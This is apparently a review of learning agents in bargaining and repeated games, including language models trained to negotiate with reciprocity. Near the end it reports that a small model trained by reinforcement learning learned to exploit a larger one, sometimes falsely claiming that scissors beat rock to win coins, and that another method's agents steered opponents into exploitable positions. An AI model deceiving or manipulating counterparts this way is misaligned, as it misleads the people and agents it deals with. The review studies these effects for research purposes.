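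Agents with very similar styles did not always reach deals. When the learners were on their own and averaged 0.01, responders still refused more than a third of offers. An agent refuses anything below its own number, with 1 per cent of slack in the test, so two agents that differ by a tiny fraction of a unit can fail to agree.

### Leaving a stingy partner

Agents in this experiment play only with their neighbours in a network, where a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. In some runs, agents can change partners. Agent i then drops neighbour j with probability (s_i − s_j)/10, where s_i is the least that i accepts and s_j is what j offers, and links to a random neighbour of j. For example, an agent that accepts no less than 4.5 has a 35 per cent chance of leaving a partner that offers 1.

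With 200 agents, 30 per cent of them fixed, this option raised the average from 2.64 to 4.45 and the share of offers that responders accepted from 57 to 87 per cent. In populations of 100, even 10 per cent of fixed agents were enough to bring the average close to 4.5. Learners sought links to agents that set the example, and one agent ended up with links to 70 others.

This is full or nearly full convergence, but it is one-sided. The learners came to 4.5 because some agents would not move from it. Any number that everyone shares gives each agent 5 units on average, because the roles of proposer and responder are random, so the payoffs do not favour 4.5 over 2 or 7. A minority that held to another number could presumably have drawn the learners there instead.

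Too much choice of partners, however, kept agents from settling on a common strategy. When agents could decline to play with partners that seemed less generous than themselves, only about half of the games took place, and agents avoided the partners they would have had to learn from.

### Selfish and prosocial contract negotiators

Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) varied the agents' reward in *Prosocial or Selfish?*. Two agents decide which of six clauses to put into a contract. Each clause is worth a positive or negative number of points to each agent, and each agent's positive values add up to 12 and its negative values to −12. An agent sees only its own values. They take turns proposing a set of clauses until one accepts by repeating the offer it has just received, or until they have made 30 offers.

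A neural network decides how many clauses of the other side's last offer to change. A fixed rule then changes the ones that raise the agent's own score the most. Every agent uses this rule, so preferences can affect how many clauses an agent changes but not how it chooses them.

A selfish agent's reward is its own points divided by 12. A prosocial agent gets the same reward, but only if both sides gain and no other contract would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Sunder and colleagues call such a deal optimal. A prosocial agent receives a penalty of 0.5 for any other deal, and both kinds of agent receive that penalty if the negotiation fails. The prosocial reward reflects a narrow form of concern for others, because an agent that gets 11 points in an optimal deal gets the same reward whether its counterpart gets 1 point or 10.

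Each pair trained for 500,000 negotiations, and the table shows the results of 30,000 more per pairing with learning switched off. In each label, the first letter is the agent's own reward and the second is its training partner's, so PS is a prosocial agent that trained with a selfish one. The best possible deals would have given each side about 0.70 on average.

| Agent A | Agent B | Trained together | Deals reached | A's score | B's score |
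|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP | PP | Yes | 96% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SS | SS | Yes | 88% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| SP | PS | Yes | 92% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| SP | SS | No | 59% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| PP | PS | No | 98% | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PP | SS | No | 90% | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| SP | PP | No | 90% | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| SS | PS | No | 93% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The selfish agent outscored the prosocial one in every mixed pairing. Tests at regular intervals during training showed that this lead did not disappear. The agents in mixed pairs had settled into complementary roles, in which one seldom conceded and the other conceded more easily. Mixed pairs also reached optimal deals more often than any other pair, in 87 per cent of all negotiations. Two prosocial agents sometimes agreed on a clause that was bad for both, which a selfish agent would have refused.

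The two selfish agents that trained together had identical rewards, but one came to earn 0.69 and the other 0.54. Sunder and colleagues explain that two stubborn agents can't reach a deal, so at least one had to learn to compromise. The agents shared one set of network weights, and their only lasting difference was an identity label, 0 or 1. The label probably worked like the tags in Axtell and colleagues' model, which let a population settle on who gets the larger share. The paper reports only one such pair, so we don't know how often this happens.

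An agent's training partner also shaped its style. When the two kinds of prosocial agent met, the one that had trained with a selfish partner scored 0.68 and the one that had trained with a prosocial partner scored 0.51. If training together made selfish and prosocial agents more alike, SP and PS should differ less than SS and PP, which had trained only with their own kind. They seem to in direct negotiations, where the gap was 0.18 between SP and PS and 0.31 between SS and PP.

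However, the outcome of a direct negotiation depends on both agents' styles. All four agents also negotiated with the same fifth agent, described below. Against it, SP scored 0.71 and PS 0.55, while SS scored 0.66 and PP 0.61, so here the agents that trained together differed more, the opposite of the result from direct negotiations. The experiment shows that selfish and prosocial styles lasted, but not whether they had moved closer together.

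### One sequence for every opponent

At each turn, the fifth agent, called the meta-agent, picks one of the offers that the other four agents would make. Its reward is the sum of both sides' points, and it trained against all four while their learning was switched off.

It learned a single sequence and used it against everyone, rather than working out which opponent it faced and choosing a style to match. It began with offers from SP, moved on to PS, and used PP if the talks were still going. It never picked SS, the agent least likely to reach a deal with a selfish opponent. This resembles an ordinary concession schedule, hard at first and softer later. It reached deals in 86 to 94 per cent of negotiations, outscored both prosocial agents and lost to both selfish ones.

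Sunder and colleagues also had 38 people play three rounds against each of the five agents. SP outscored its human counterpart in 68 per cent of the games that ended in a deal, compared with 37 per cent for PP. SP's average score was only slightly higher than PP's (0.61 against 0.58), but people earned much less against SP (0.39) than against PP (0.62). The selfish style outscored people mainly by leaving them with less, and it also led to more failed negotiations.

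### Opponents that concede by the clock

A learning agent can converge with a counterpart that never changes only by fully adopting the counterpart's style. It may do better by exploiting the counterpart instead. Chang (2020) showed this in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using opponents that lower their demands on a fixed schedule. The learner and its opponent divide three issues within 20 rounds. The issues are worth 1, 2 and 3 points to the learner and 3, 2 and 1 to the opponent, so each could get at most 6. The Nash bargaining solution gives each 4.

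Because the opponent's demands depend only on the time, the learner's problem is largely one of when to close. Scale the gains so that the most the learner can get is 1. By the classical concession formula, with 1/c as the exponent, the opponent is willing to leave it (t/T)^(1/c) in round t of T, so a higher c means earlier concessions. If each round of delay also multiplies the value of a deal by d, the learner wants to maximise

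(t/T)^(1/c) × d^t.

The slope of the logarithm of this expression is 1/(ct) + ln d, and it is zero at

t = −1/(c × ln d).

If the best time falls after the deadline, the learner should wait until the deadline. Against an opponent that concedes steadily (c = 1), the best time is about round 9.5 if the loss is 10 per cent per round. If the loss is 1 per cent per round, the learner should wait until the deadline.

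Chang's learner did not have this formula and had to find the right moment by trial and error. When its task was to accept or refuse offers, it tended to accept a little too early, since it lost a point if it missed the deadline. When it made the offers itself and there was no penalty for delay, it learned to make proposals that the opponent would refuse, and made an acceptable one only near the end. Against an opponent that conceded steadily, it averaged about 5 points out of 6. A typical deal gave it all of the two issues it valued most and left the opponent with 3 points.

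How far the learner exploited its opponent depended on how the opponent reacted. A simple tit-for-tat opponent, which answers concessions in proportion, measured them by its own values. It gave away the issue it cared about most and also lost out. Another tit-for-tat opponent estimated the learner's priorities from its offers, and the two settled near the Nash solution after only four moves. In each case, the learner adapted to its opponent's behavior but, unlike opponent-aware methods, did not try to influence how the opponent learns.

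Chang also trained two selfish networks together, one making offers and the other accepting or refusing them. At first, the proposer took most of the surplus. About halfway through training, the responder began to let negotiations fail, although both sides lost a point when it did, and the proposer then offered more. Chang describes the refusals as non-credible threats, which a rational agent would not carry out. Gale and colleagues' responders lost little by refusing, but this one learned to refuse despite a real loss, again without any preference for fairness. Chang tried only one set of values for the issues, so the result may not hold in general.

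### Social value orientation

Selfish and prosocial are two points on a scale. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the way a person likes to see rewards distributed between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built it into the reward as an angle. If agent i earns r_i and the others in its group earn r̄ on average, the angle it observes is

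θ = arctan(r̄ / r_i).

The agent has a target angle θ* and learns to maximise

U_i = r_i − w × |θ* − θ|,

where the weight w determines how much the distribution matters. An agent with a target of 0° wants all of the reward for itself, one with 45° wants an equal split, and one with 90° wants everything to go to the others.

An agent that earns 3 while the others average 1 observes an angle of 18.4°. If its target is 45°, it is 26.6° off and loses w times that amount. It loses the same amount if it earns 1 and the others average 3. Fehr and Schmidt's players, by contrast, may mind being behind more than being ahead. The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so earnings of 30 and 10 count as no more unequal than 3 and 1.

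McKee and colleagues tested these agents in two games that resemble bargaining only in their mix of common and opposed interests. In HarvestPatch, players collect apples that grow back unless someone takes the last one in a patch. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river. Each population had 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In uniform populations, all agents shared a target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°.

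In the uniform populations of altruists, all agents had the same preference but took on very different roles. Most worked for the benefit of others, and a few collected the apples, against their own preference, because somebody had to receive the reward. On a scale where 1 means equal earnings, these populations scored only 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup, while mixed populations with an average target of 75° scored 0.76 and 0.87. The mixed populations collected more than three times as much in total as the altruists in Cleanup, but a quarter less in HarvestPatch.

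The authors conclude that diversity helps, since the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones in both games. But they did not train uniform populations at 75°, so the average target may explain part of the difference. At 45°, the only average that both kinds of population share, the mixed populations collected somewhat more in HarvestPatch (764 compared with 666), but their results varied widely. In Cleanup, both kinds collected almost nothing at that average. Among the mixed populations, those with a wider spread of targets had slightly higher median earnings in HarvestPatch if the average target was high. The spread had no clear effect in Cleanup.

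The paper's more direct evidence comes from one successful mixed population in each game, observed for 100 episodes after training. Agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch, and they cleaned more of the river. Even after training together, the agents still behaved differently, in line with their different preferences.

### Acting alike with different tastes

Agents with different preferences can still come to behave alike if they all do worse otherwise. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), 24 agents eat berries of five colours. Each agent gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. Agents can recolour unripe berries, and berries ripen faster when more of them share a colour. An agent that prefers red therefore does better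 in an all-blue field than in a mixed one, but best in an all-red one.

Each agent learns by habit, using its own neural network to adjust the values it assigns to actions as rewards come in. It does not plan ahead and has no model of the game's rules. Köster and colleagues report that the agents established common colours, sometimes switched from one to another, and worked against their own favourite when coordination required it.

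The game fits Stastny and colleagues' definition of a bargaining problem, since the agents disagree about which colour is best. It is not a negotiation, because the agents make no offers, though they can temporarily remove one another from the game. The agents' behaviour became more alike, but their tastes did not change. Their rewards differed, because those whose favourite colour prevailed earned twice as much per berry as the rest.

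In contract negotiation, by contrast, the agents can gain without behaving alike. A selfish agent and a prosocial one can agree on a contract because one of them concedes, which may be why their styles stayed different.

### Who ends up cleaning the river

A later study of Harvest and Cleanup again found lasting differences and showed that some are predictable. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) placed groups of 5 to 20 agents in a network and added the rewards of certain neighbours to each agent's own reward. Without these social preferences, five agents that learned independently all earned about the same.

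One of the networks is a star, with a hub linked to four outer agents. If every agent cares about all its neighbours, the hub's reward includes the earnings of four other agents, while each outer agent's reward includes those of only one other agent, the hub. The hub gains as much from an apple a neighbour eats as from one it eats itself. With these preferences, the hub became a full-time cleaner in all five training runs of Cleanup. When agents instead cared only about the neighbour that best connects them to the rest, which in the star is the hub, the hub did almost no cleaning and lived off the others' work.

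Gao and Ventresca also tried agents that care only about neighbours with whom they form a triangle. Within a triangle, some agents cleaned and others harvested, and who did which varied between runs. Agents outside the triangle harvested and never cleaned. They had no reason to change, because the cleaners could not make their cleaning conditional on getting anything in return.

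## When does reciprocity spread, and when is it exploited?

An agent that can make its cooperation depend on its partner's behaviour has more influence than the cleaners in Gao and Ventresca's network, because even a selfish partner may then gain by cooperating. Whether such reciprocity spreads depends on how the other agents learn. An agent can also set its conditions so that its partner cooperates but receives a smaller payoff than the agent does.

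### Tit-for-tat and forgiveness

Researchers usually study reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

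A reactive strategy responds only to the partner's last move. Its two parameters are p, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. Written as (p, q), always defecting is (0, 0), always cooperating is (1, 1), and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is (1, 0). The value of q measures forgiveness, and the difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. Players that always cooperate or always defect have an r of zero because they don't respond to their partner.

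Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another accident can leave both defecting. With rare random mistakes, their long-run average is only 2.25.

Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. If it forgives too often, though, its partner can profit by defecting. Suppose the partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 5 − 3 = 2 in the first round. In the next round, the generous player punishes it with probability 1 − q, and the partner then gets 0 instead of 3. The defection does not pay as long as

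3 × (1 − q) ≥ 2, which means q ≤ ⅓.

A partner that defects in every round averages 5q + 1 × (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is more than 3 only if q is above one half. The limit of one third is stricter, so it is the most a player can forgive without inviting defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Prisoner’s Dilemma* generalizes this limit to any payoffs as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), where T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0 here. When two players forgive a third of the time, an accidental defection leads to two punishments on average before they cooperate again.

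*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) describes an early computer experiment by Nowak and Sigmund in which 99 random reactive strategies competed with one close to tit-for-tat. Generous tit-for-tat eventually drove out all the others. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that populations of imitators more often end up defecting. If new strategies keep appearing, the population cycles between cooperation and defection. Tit-for-tat allows generous players to spread, followed by unconditional cooperators, whom defectors then exploit.

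### From cooperation to concessions

In bargaining, making a concession corresponds to cooperating, and holding out corresponds to defecting. The comparison works best when the same two agents deal with each other many times and value things differently. For example, delivering a day early might cost a supplier $1 but be worth $3 to the buyer. If the buyer can return the favour next month, both gain from trading such concessions, though each would gain more by receiving them without making any.

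In a single negotiation over price, by contrast, ten cents off a bag of rice costs the seller exactly what it gives the buyer, so matching each other's concessions creates no value unless it keeps the talks from failing. If the talks might fail, the situation is closer to the hawk–dove game of Arigapudi and colleagues. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a partner that always defects is to defect too, which earns 1 instead of 0. When a failed deal leaves both sides with nothing, a selfish agent does better to give in to a stubborn one, so it gives up more by punishing stubbornness than it would by punishing defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

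Bargainers also need a common measure of concessions. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can see whether a move is cooperation or defection. Concessions are harder to compare, which is why one of Chang's tit-for-tat opponents lost out.

### Extortion

Chang's learner exploited fixed opponents, but a fixed strategy can also exploit a partner that learns. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts Press and Dyson's discovery that a player in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can use a strategy that depends only on the last round to force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. An extortionate strategy ensures that the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is χ times the partner's, where χ is greater than 1.

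*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an extortioner with χ = 3. The extortioner defects in the first round and after any round in which its partner defected. After a round in which the partner cooperated, the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.692 if it also cooperated in that round and 0.538 if it defected. This is not a reactive strategy, because it depends on the extortioner's own last move as well as its partner's. We can calculate from these probabilities what a partner earns if it cooperates at random in a given share of rounds.

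| Partner cooperates | Partner's average payoff | Extortioner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A partner that learns from its own payoffs moves down this table, because each increase in cooperation earns it more. It ends up cooperating in every round, even though the extortioner defects in more than a third of them. A selfish learner accepts this because it earns 1.91, whereas both agents would get 1 if it held out for equal treatment. The two settle into complementary roles, with the extortioner exploiting its partner.

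Extortioners do badly with each other. Each would have to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so both get 1. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that extortion becomes tit-for-tat when χ, the ratio of the extortioner's gain to the other player's, is 1. A reciprocal agent and an extortioner can therefore differ only in their value of χ.

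People do not always give in to extortion as a selfish learner would. McAvoy and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing it was one. Some faced the extortioner from the table, and others faced a generous program that paid exactly as much for extra cooperation. In both groups, students cooperated 31.3 per cent of the time in the first three rounds. By the last three, the rate had risen to 85.4 per cent against the generous program but only 33.3 per cent against the extortioner.

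The difference disappeared in a version where participants knew they were playing a computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that, in long games of that kind, more than half of the extortionate programs came to earn more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The students who refused to give in probably did so because they thought another person was treating them unfairly. A learning agent that counts only its own payoff does not have this reason to refuse.

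### Fast and slow learners

Wolfe and Plotkin studied what happens when a whole population of selfish agents learns reactive strategies at once. In their version of the game, cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b. If player 1 cooperates at a long-run rate x₁, player 2 cooperates at a rate of q₂ + r₂x₁. Player 1's payoff per round is therefore

b × (q₂ + r₂x₁) − c × x₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c) × x₁.

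An agent gains by cooperating more only if its partner reciprocates strongly enough, with r₂ greater than c/b. In the main simulations b was 1 and c was ½, so the threshold was ½. With these payoffs, generous tit-for-tat forgives half of all defections, rather than a third as before. Its r is exactly at the threshold, so its partner gets the same payoff whatever the partner does.

The simulated population had 2,500 agents with random values of p and q. At every step, each agent played all the others and, without copying any of them, adjusted both numbers in the direction that raised its own average payoff fastest. When all the agents had a learning rate of 0.2, they came to always defect. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, they approached generous tit-for-tat and earned nearly as much as they would have if they had all always cooperated.

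Reciprocity survives because some agents learn slowly. At the start, the average r is zero, so cooperation brings no benefit and every agent lowers both p and q. The fast learners soon defect almost all the time, while the slow ones have hardly changed. From then on, the slow learners face mostly defectors and rarely get to respond to cooperation, so their p has almost no effect on their payoff, while their q still matters. In a population of only defectors, q would fall 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that began with a high p therefore lose their forgiveness but keep returning cooperation, which makes them nearly tit-for-tat players.

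Once forgiveness has collapsed everywhere, these agents make it worthwhile for others to cooperate again. The most reciprocal agents benefit first and raise p further, and the rest follow. When most partners reciprocate strongly, agents also benefit from forgiving them, and q rises towards one half. Above that level, forgiving agents become easy to exploit. In the simulation, a few agents then lowered their p, and the others responded by forgiving less. After 25,000 steps, all but one of the agents had the highest possible p, and most had a q close to one half.

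Wolfe and Plotkin also changed the learning rates partway through. Populations that started with different rates still recovered when all agents were given the same low rate after forgiveness had collapsed. Populations that started with equal rates still ended in defection when different rates were introduced at that point. Slow learners therefore matter mainly during the collapse, when they preserve a habit that the others give up. Slow learners helped in the same way after shocks. Wolfe and Plotkin randomly changed the strategies of some agents in populations at generous tit-for-tat, in 500 simulations with equal rates and 500 with different ones. All the populations with different rates returned to full reciprocity, and none of those with equal rates did.

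The agents clearly converged through learning, from random styles to nearly the same one, but they all had the same selfish preference. Agents with equal learning rates also reached a similar outcome when their updates contained a little random noise. In populations of ten, the result often varied from run to run. The model leaves out extortion, which, according to the paper, might change what happens after forgiveness collapses.

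### Combining fairness and efficiency

If agents can have different preferences, selfish learners may lose out to others. McAvoy and colleagues compared a selfish learner with one that follows a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. In their simulations, two players repeat a game many times, with strategies that depend on what both did in the last round. Now and then, a player considers a small random change to its strategy. The selfish learner accepts the change if it would raise its own payoff. The team learner first draws one of two goals at random. With probability

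ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)²/(2σ²)),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' current payoffs, it accepts the change if it would raise their sum. Otherwise, it accepts the change if it would narrow the gap between them.

The parameter σ sets how much inequality the team learner tolerates. In the main example, σ was 0.1, and cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2. At that value of σ, the learner always tries to raise the total payoff when the two payoffs are equal, but does so 61 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.1 and only about 1 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.3.

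Two selfish learners usually ended in mutual defection and reached mutual cooperation in about 6 per cent of runs. Most pairs cooperated when one of them was a team learner, which tries both to raise the total payoff and to narrow the gap between its own payoff and its partner's. In mutual defection the payoffs are equal, so the team learner tries cooperating to raise the total. Its payoff then falls below its partner's, and it changes its strategy to narrow the gap. Pursuing both goals leads it to cooperate conditionally, until cooperation becomes the selfish partner's best reply too. Both goals are necessary, because learners that pursued only the total cooperated unconditionally and were exploited, while learners that pursued only a smaller gap ended with equal but low payoffs.

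The two rules then competed under the replicator equation. When payoffs were measured after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning took over. When they were measured after about 60 steps, team learning spread even if only one agent in a thousand used it at the start. The selfish learner in each mixed pair earned at least as much as the team learner, but selfish learning still died out because selfish learners did so badly with one another.

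The main exceptions are closer to bargaining. In the hero game, two players do best by choosing different actions, but each wants to be the one who gets more. Two selfish learners settle on one of the two unequal outcomes, which gives them the highest possible average payoff. The replicator equation depends only on average payoffs, so team learners, which take turns, have no advantage. Selfish learning can therefore last where agents easily reach deals and disagree mainly about who gets the larger share.

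The team learner also has to determine whether a change would narrow the gap in payoffs, which it often couldn't do in a negotiation with hidden reservation prices.

### Remembering favours

*A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing* (Brooks, Powers and Borg, 2020) simulates 96 agents that only have to remember who has helped them. Each agent represents a household that wants to run appliances in four particular hours of the day. Every morning, the system assigns the hours at random, with no more than 16 households in any hour, and the agents then try to swap them.

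Selfish agents accept a swap only if it gives them an hour they want. Social agents also accept swaps that make no difference to them if they owe the other agent a favour, meaning that agent has accepted one of their requests. In a second version without any record of favours, social agents accept every harmless swap. At the end of each day, some agents compare themselves with another agent chosen at random. If the other agent got more of the hours it wanted, they copy its type with a probability equal to the difference in satisfaction.

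When all agents were social, those that kept no record of favours reached the best possible satisfaction, about 91 per cent, on the first day if they could make enough swaps, while those that tracked favours needed about 100 days. But in mixed populations without a record, selfish agents took advantage of the social agents' willingness to swap and gave little in return. Neither type died out within 500 days, and the population often stayed split about evenly. With a record, social agents helped mainly those that had helped them, and imitation all but eliminated the selfish type.

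Even after 500 days, the population's average satisfaction was only slightly higher with a record than without one. The favours also never required social agents to give up an hour they wanted. Real concessions in bargaining require an agent to give up something it wants, so reciprocating them is riskier.

### Influencing what a partner learns

None of the learners discussed so far takes into account that its partner is learning too. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues proposed a method that does, called learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA).

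Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected payoffs, and suppose that each policy depends on a single number, θ₁ for agent 1 and θ₂ for agent 2. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while θ₂ stays the same. A LOLA agent expects its partner to take a learning step of its own,

Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

where η is the partner's learning rate. It then tries to raise its payoff after that step, which is approximately

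V₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The second term is the size of the partner's step multiplied by its value to agent 1. Agent 1 can influence the step, because the partner's best direction depends on θ₁. LOLA therefore adds the following term to the ordinary gradient:

η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

In Wolfe and Plotkin's game, a partner learns to cooperate less with an agent whose r is 0 and more with one whose r is 1. An ordinary selfish learner ignores this effect of its own r, but a LOLA agent takes it into account and so has a reason to reciprocate.

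LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, therefore adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. It builds on the advantage of an action, which is how much better the agent did after taking it than it does on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action in round t more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

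A₁(t) + β × γ × A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) × A₁(k),

where the sum runs over the earlier rounds k, A₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term and γ gives recent rounds more weight.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9 and there has been one earlier round. The agent makes a concession with an advantage of −1 for itself and 3 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the earlier round was 2, the extra term is 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 × 2 = 4.86. Adding the agent's own −1 gives 3.86, so training makes the agent more likely to concede after a good round. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −5.86, and training makes the agent less likely to concede after a bad round.

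### Language models that reciprocate

Piche and colleagues tested the method in three games of ten rounds each. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They called the moves A and B to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to an agent, and both agents can see all the values. They propose at the same time how much of each item to keep. If their claims to an item exceed the amount available, they share it in proportion to the claims.

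Trust-and-Split adds messages and private information. Ten coins are worth 10 points each to one agent and 1 point each to the other. Each agent sees only its own hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who has the higher value. Each agent sends one message and then makes its claim. Afterwards both see the hands, so they can detect lies. If both claim all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the agent with the lower value claims nothing, the other gets 100, and over many rounds each averages 50. This concession creates value because the agent making it gives up 5 points while its partner gains another 50.

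The baselines were several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on their own rewards. All became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin.

The next experiment used Advantage Alignment to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight random seeds. In half the training games, it played against earlier versions of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperated. Against a program that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected as well. The table gives the average points per round in the other two games, with the first agent's score before the slash.

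| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned and aligned | 109.8 / 109.8 | 41.6 / 41.6 |
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 / 82.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 |
| Aligned and greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Aligned and cooperative | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |

"Aligned" agents were trained with Advantage Alignment. The greedy and cooperative agents in Split No-Comm were fixed programs. In Trust-and-Split, they were models that had learned to maximise their own reward (greedy) or the sum of both rewards (cooperative).

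A greedy partner gained little from an aligned agent and a great deal from a cooperative one. Models that have not trained for such games can be easy to exploit. The same small Qwen model learned by ordinary reinforcement learning against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which ran with low reasoning effort and did not learn. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the large model accepted this and let it have the coins. A learner trained against a fixed aligned agent could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate. This convergence was one-sided, as in de Jong and colleagues' ultimatum game.

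Prompts had less effect than training. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat largely did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

The training did not always work. In both division games, two of the eight runs ended with greedy agents, compared with every run without the extra term. A different model, Olmo3 7B, began to produce malformed text when trained with the same settings. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which competing companies would be unlikely to share, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

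### Partners that never punish

Aligned agents earned more than the cooperators they met, by 31 points per round in Split No-Comm and by 8 in Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues call this partial exploitation, which leaves open whether the training teaches reciprocity or a mild form of extortion.

The two greedy runs probably account for much of the gap. If their agents treated cooperators the way the other greedy agents did, the remaining six runs would have averaged about 131 points to the cooperators' 114 in Split No-Comm, and both sides would have earned about 43 in Trust-and-Split. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that a successfully trained agent takes somewhat more than its share in Split No-Comm and roughly an equal share in Trust-and-Split.

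These results don't fit extortion in the strict sense, because two extortioners earn no more together than two defectors, while two aligned agents did much better than two greedy ones. The aligned agents are closer to tit-for-tat, except that in Split No-Comm they seem to test how much a partner will tolerate. A generous tit-for-tat player would never take advantage of an unconditional cooperator. McAvoy and colleagues' team learner probably wouldn't do so for long either, because it switches to pursuing fairness as the gap in payoffs grows.

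Opponent-aware learning does not inherently favour fair outcomes. LOLA's extra term rewards any change in the partner that benefits the agent, even if the partner is learning to give in. Piche and colleagues mention a related method, ShapeLLM, with which language-model agents learned to steer opponents into exploitable positions. A reciprocal agent's effect on its partner therefore depends on the rewards and partners it trains with, and on whether the partner can resist.

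Piche and colleagues always paired agents from training runs with the same seed, so the scores for two aligned agents come from self-play. In both games, the obvious cooperative plan is to give each item to the agent that values it more, and an agent can recognise a greedy claim by comparing it with that plan. Other reciprocal methods, such as approximate Markov tit-for-tat, also need a standard of cooperation to identify a defection, and two agents that trained separately may not share the same standard.

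## Why do fair agents trained separately fail to agree?

The prisoner's dilemma has an obvious standard of cooperation, so two developers who never talk to each other will probably both train for it. Stastny and colleagues argue that many negotiations have no such standard, so two agents can fail to agree because each tries to be fair in its own way. They call this normative disagreement.

### Four rules for one game

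In the main example, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Both agreements are efficient, because switching from one to the other makes one player worse off.

The table applies four well-known welfare functions to this game, assuming the players can also decide by a coin flip whose result they both see.

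| Welfare function | What it looks for | Choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Largest total gain | Both play B | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | Largest minimum gain | Both play S | (2, 2) |
| Nash | Largest product of gains | Fair coin | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each player's best possible gain | Fair coin | (3, 1.5) |

If the players agree on B with probability p and on S otherwise, their expected payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The Nash product is then

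(2 + 2p) × (2 − p) = 4 + 2p × (1 − p),

which is 4 for either agreement alone and reaches its maximum of 4.5 at p = ½. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also picks the coin, because 3 out of a possible 4 and 1.5 out of a possible 2 are both 75 per cent.

All four rules are impartial, which means that swapping the players' names doesn't change the ranking. Impartiality alone rules out some demands. If the two agreements paid (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would justify insisting on the second. In a symmetric game with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin toss satisfies every impartial rule. But in the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), different impartial rules rank the agreements differently.

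Much of this disagreement is about units. If we halve the first player's numbers, the agreements are worth (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the coin toss satisfies all four rules. This change of scale affects the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, but not the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, because the first two compare one player's points with the other's. Designers therefore have to decide whether a point for one company is worth as much as a point for another, and they may reasonably decide differently.

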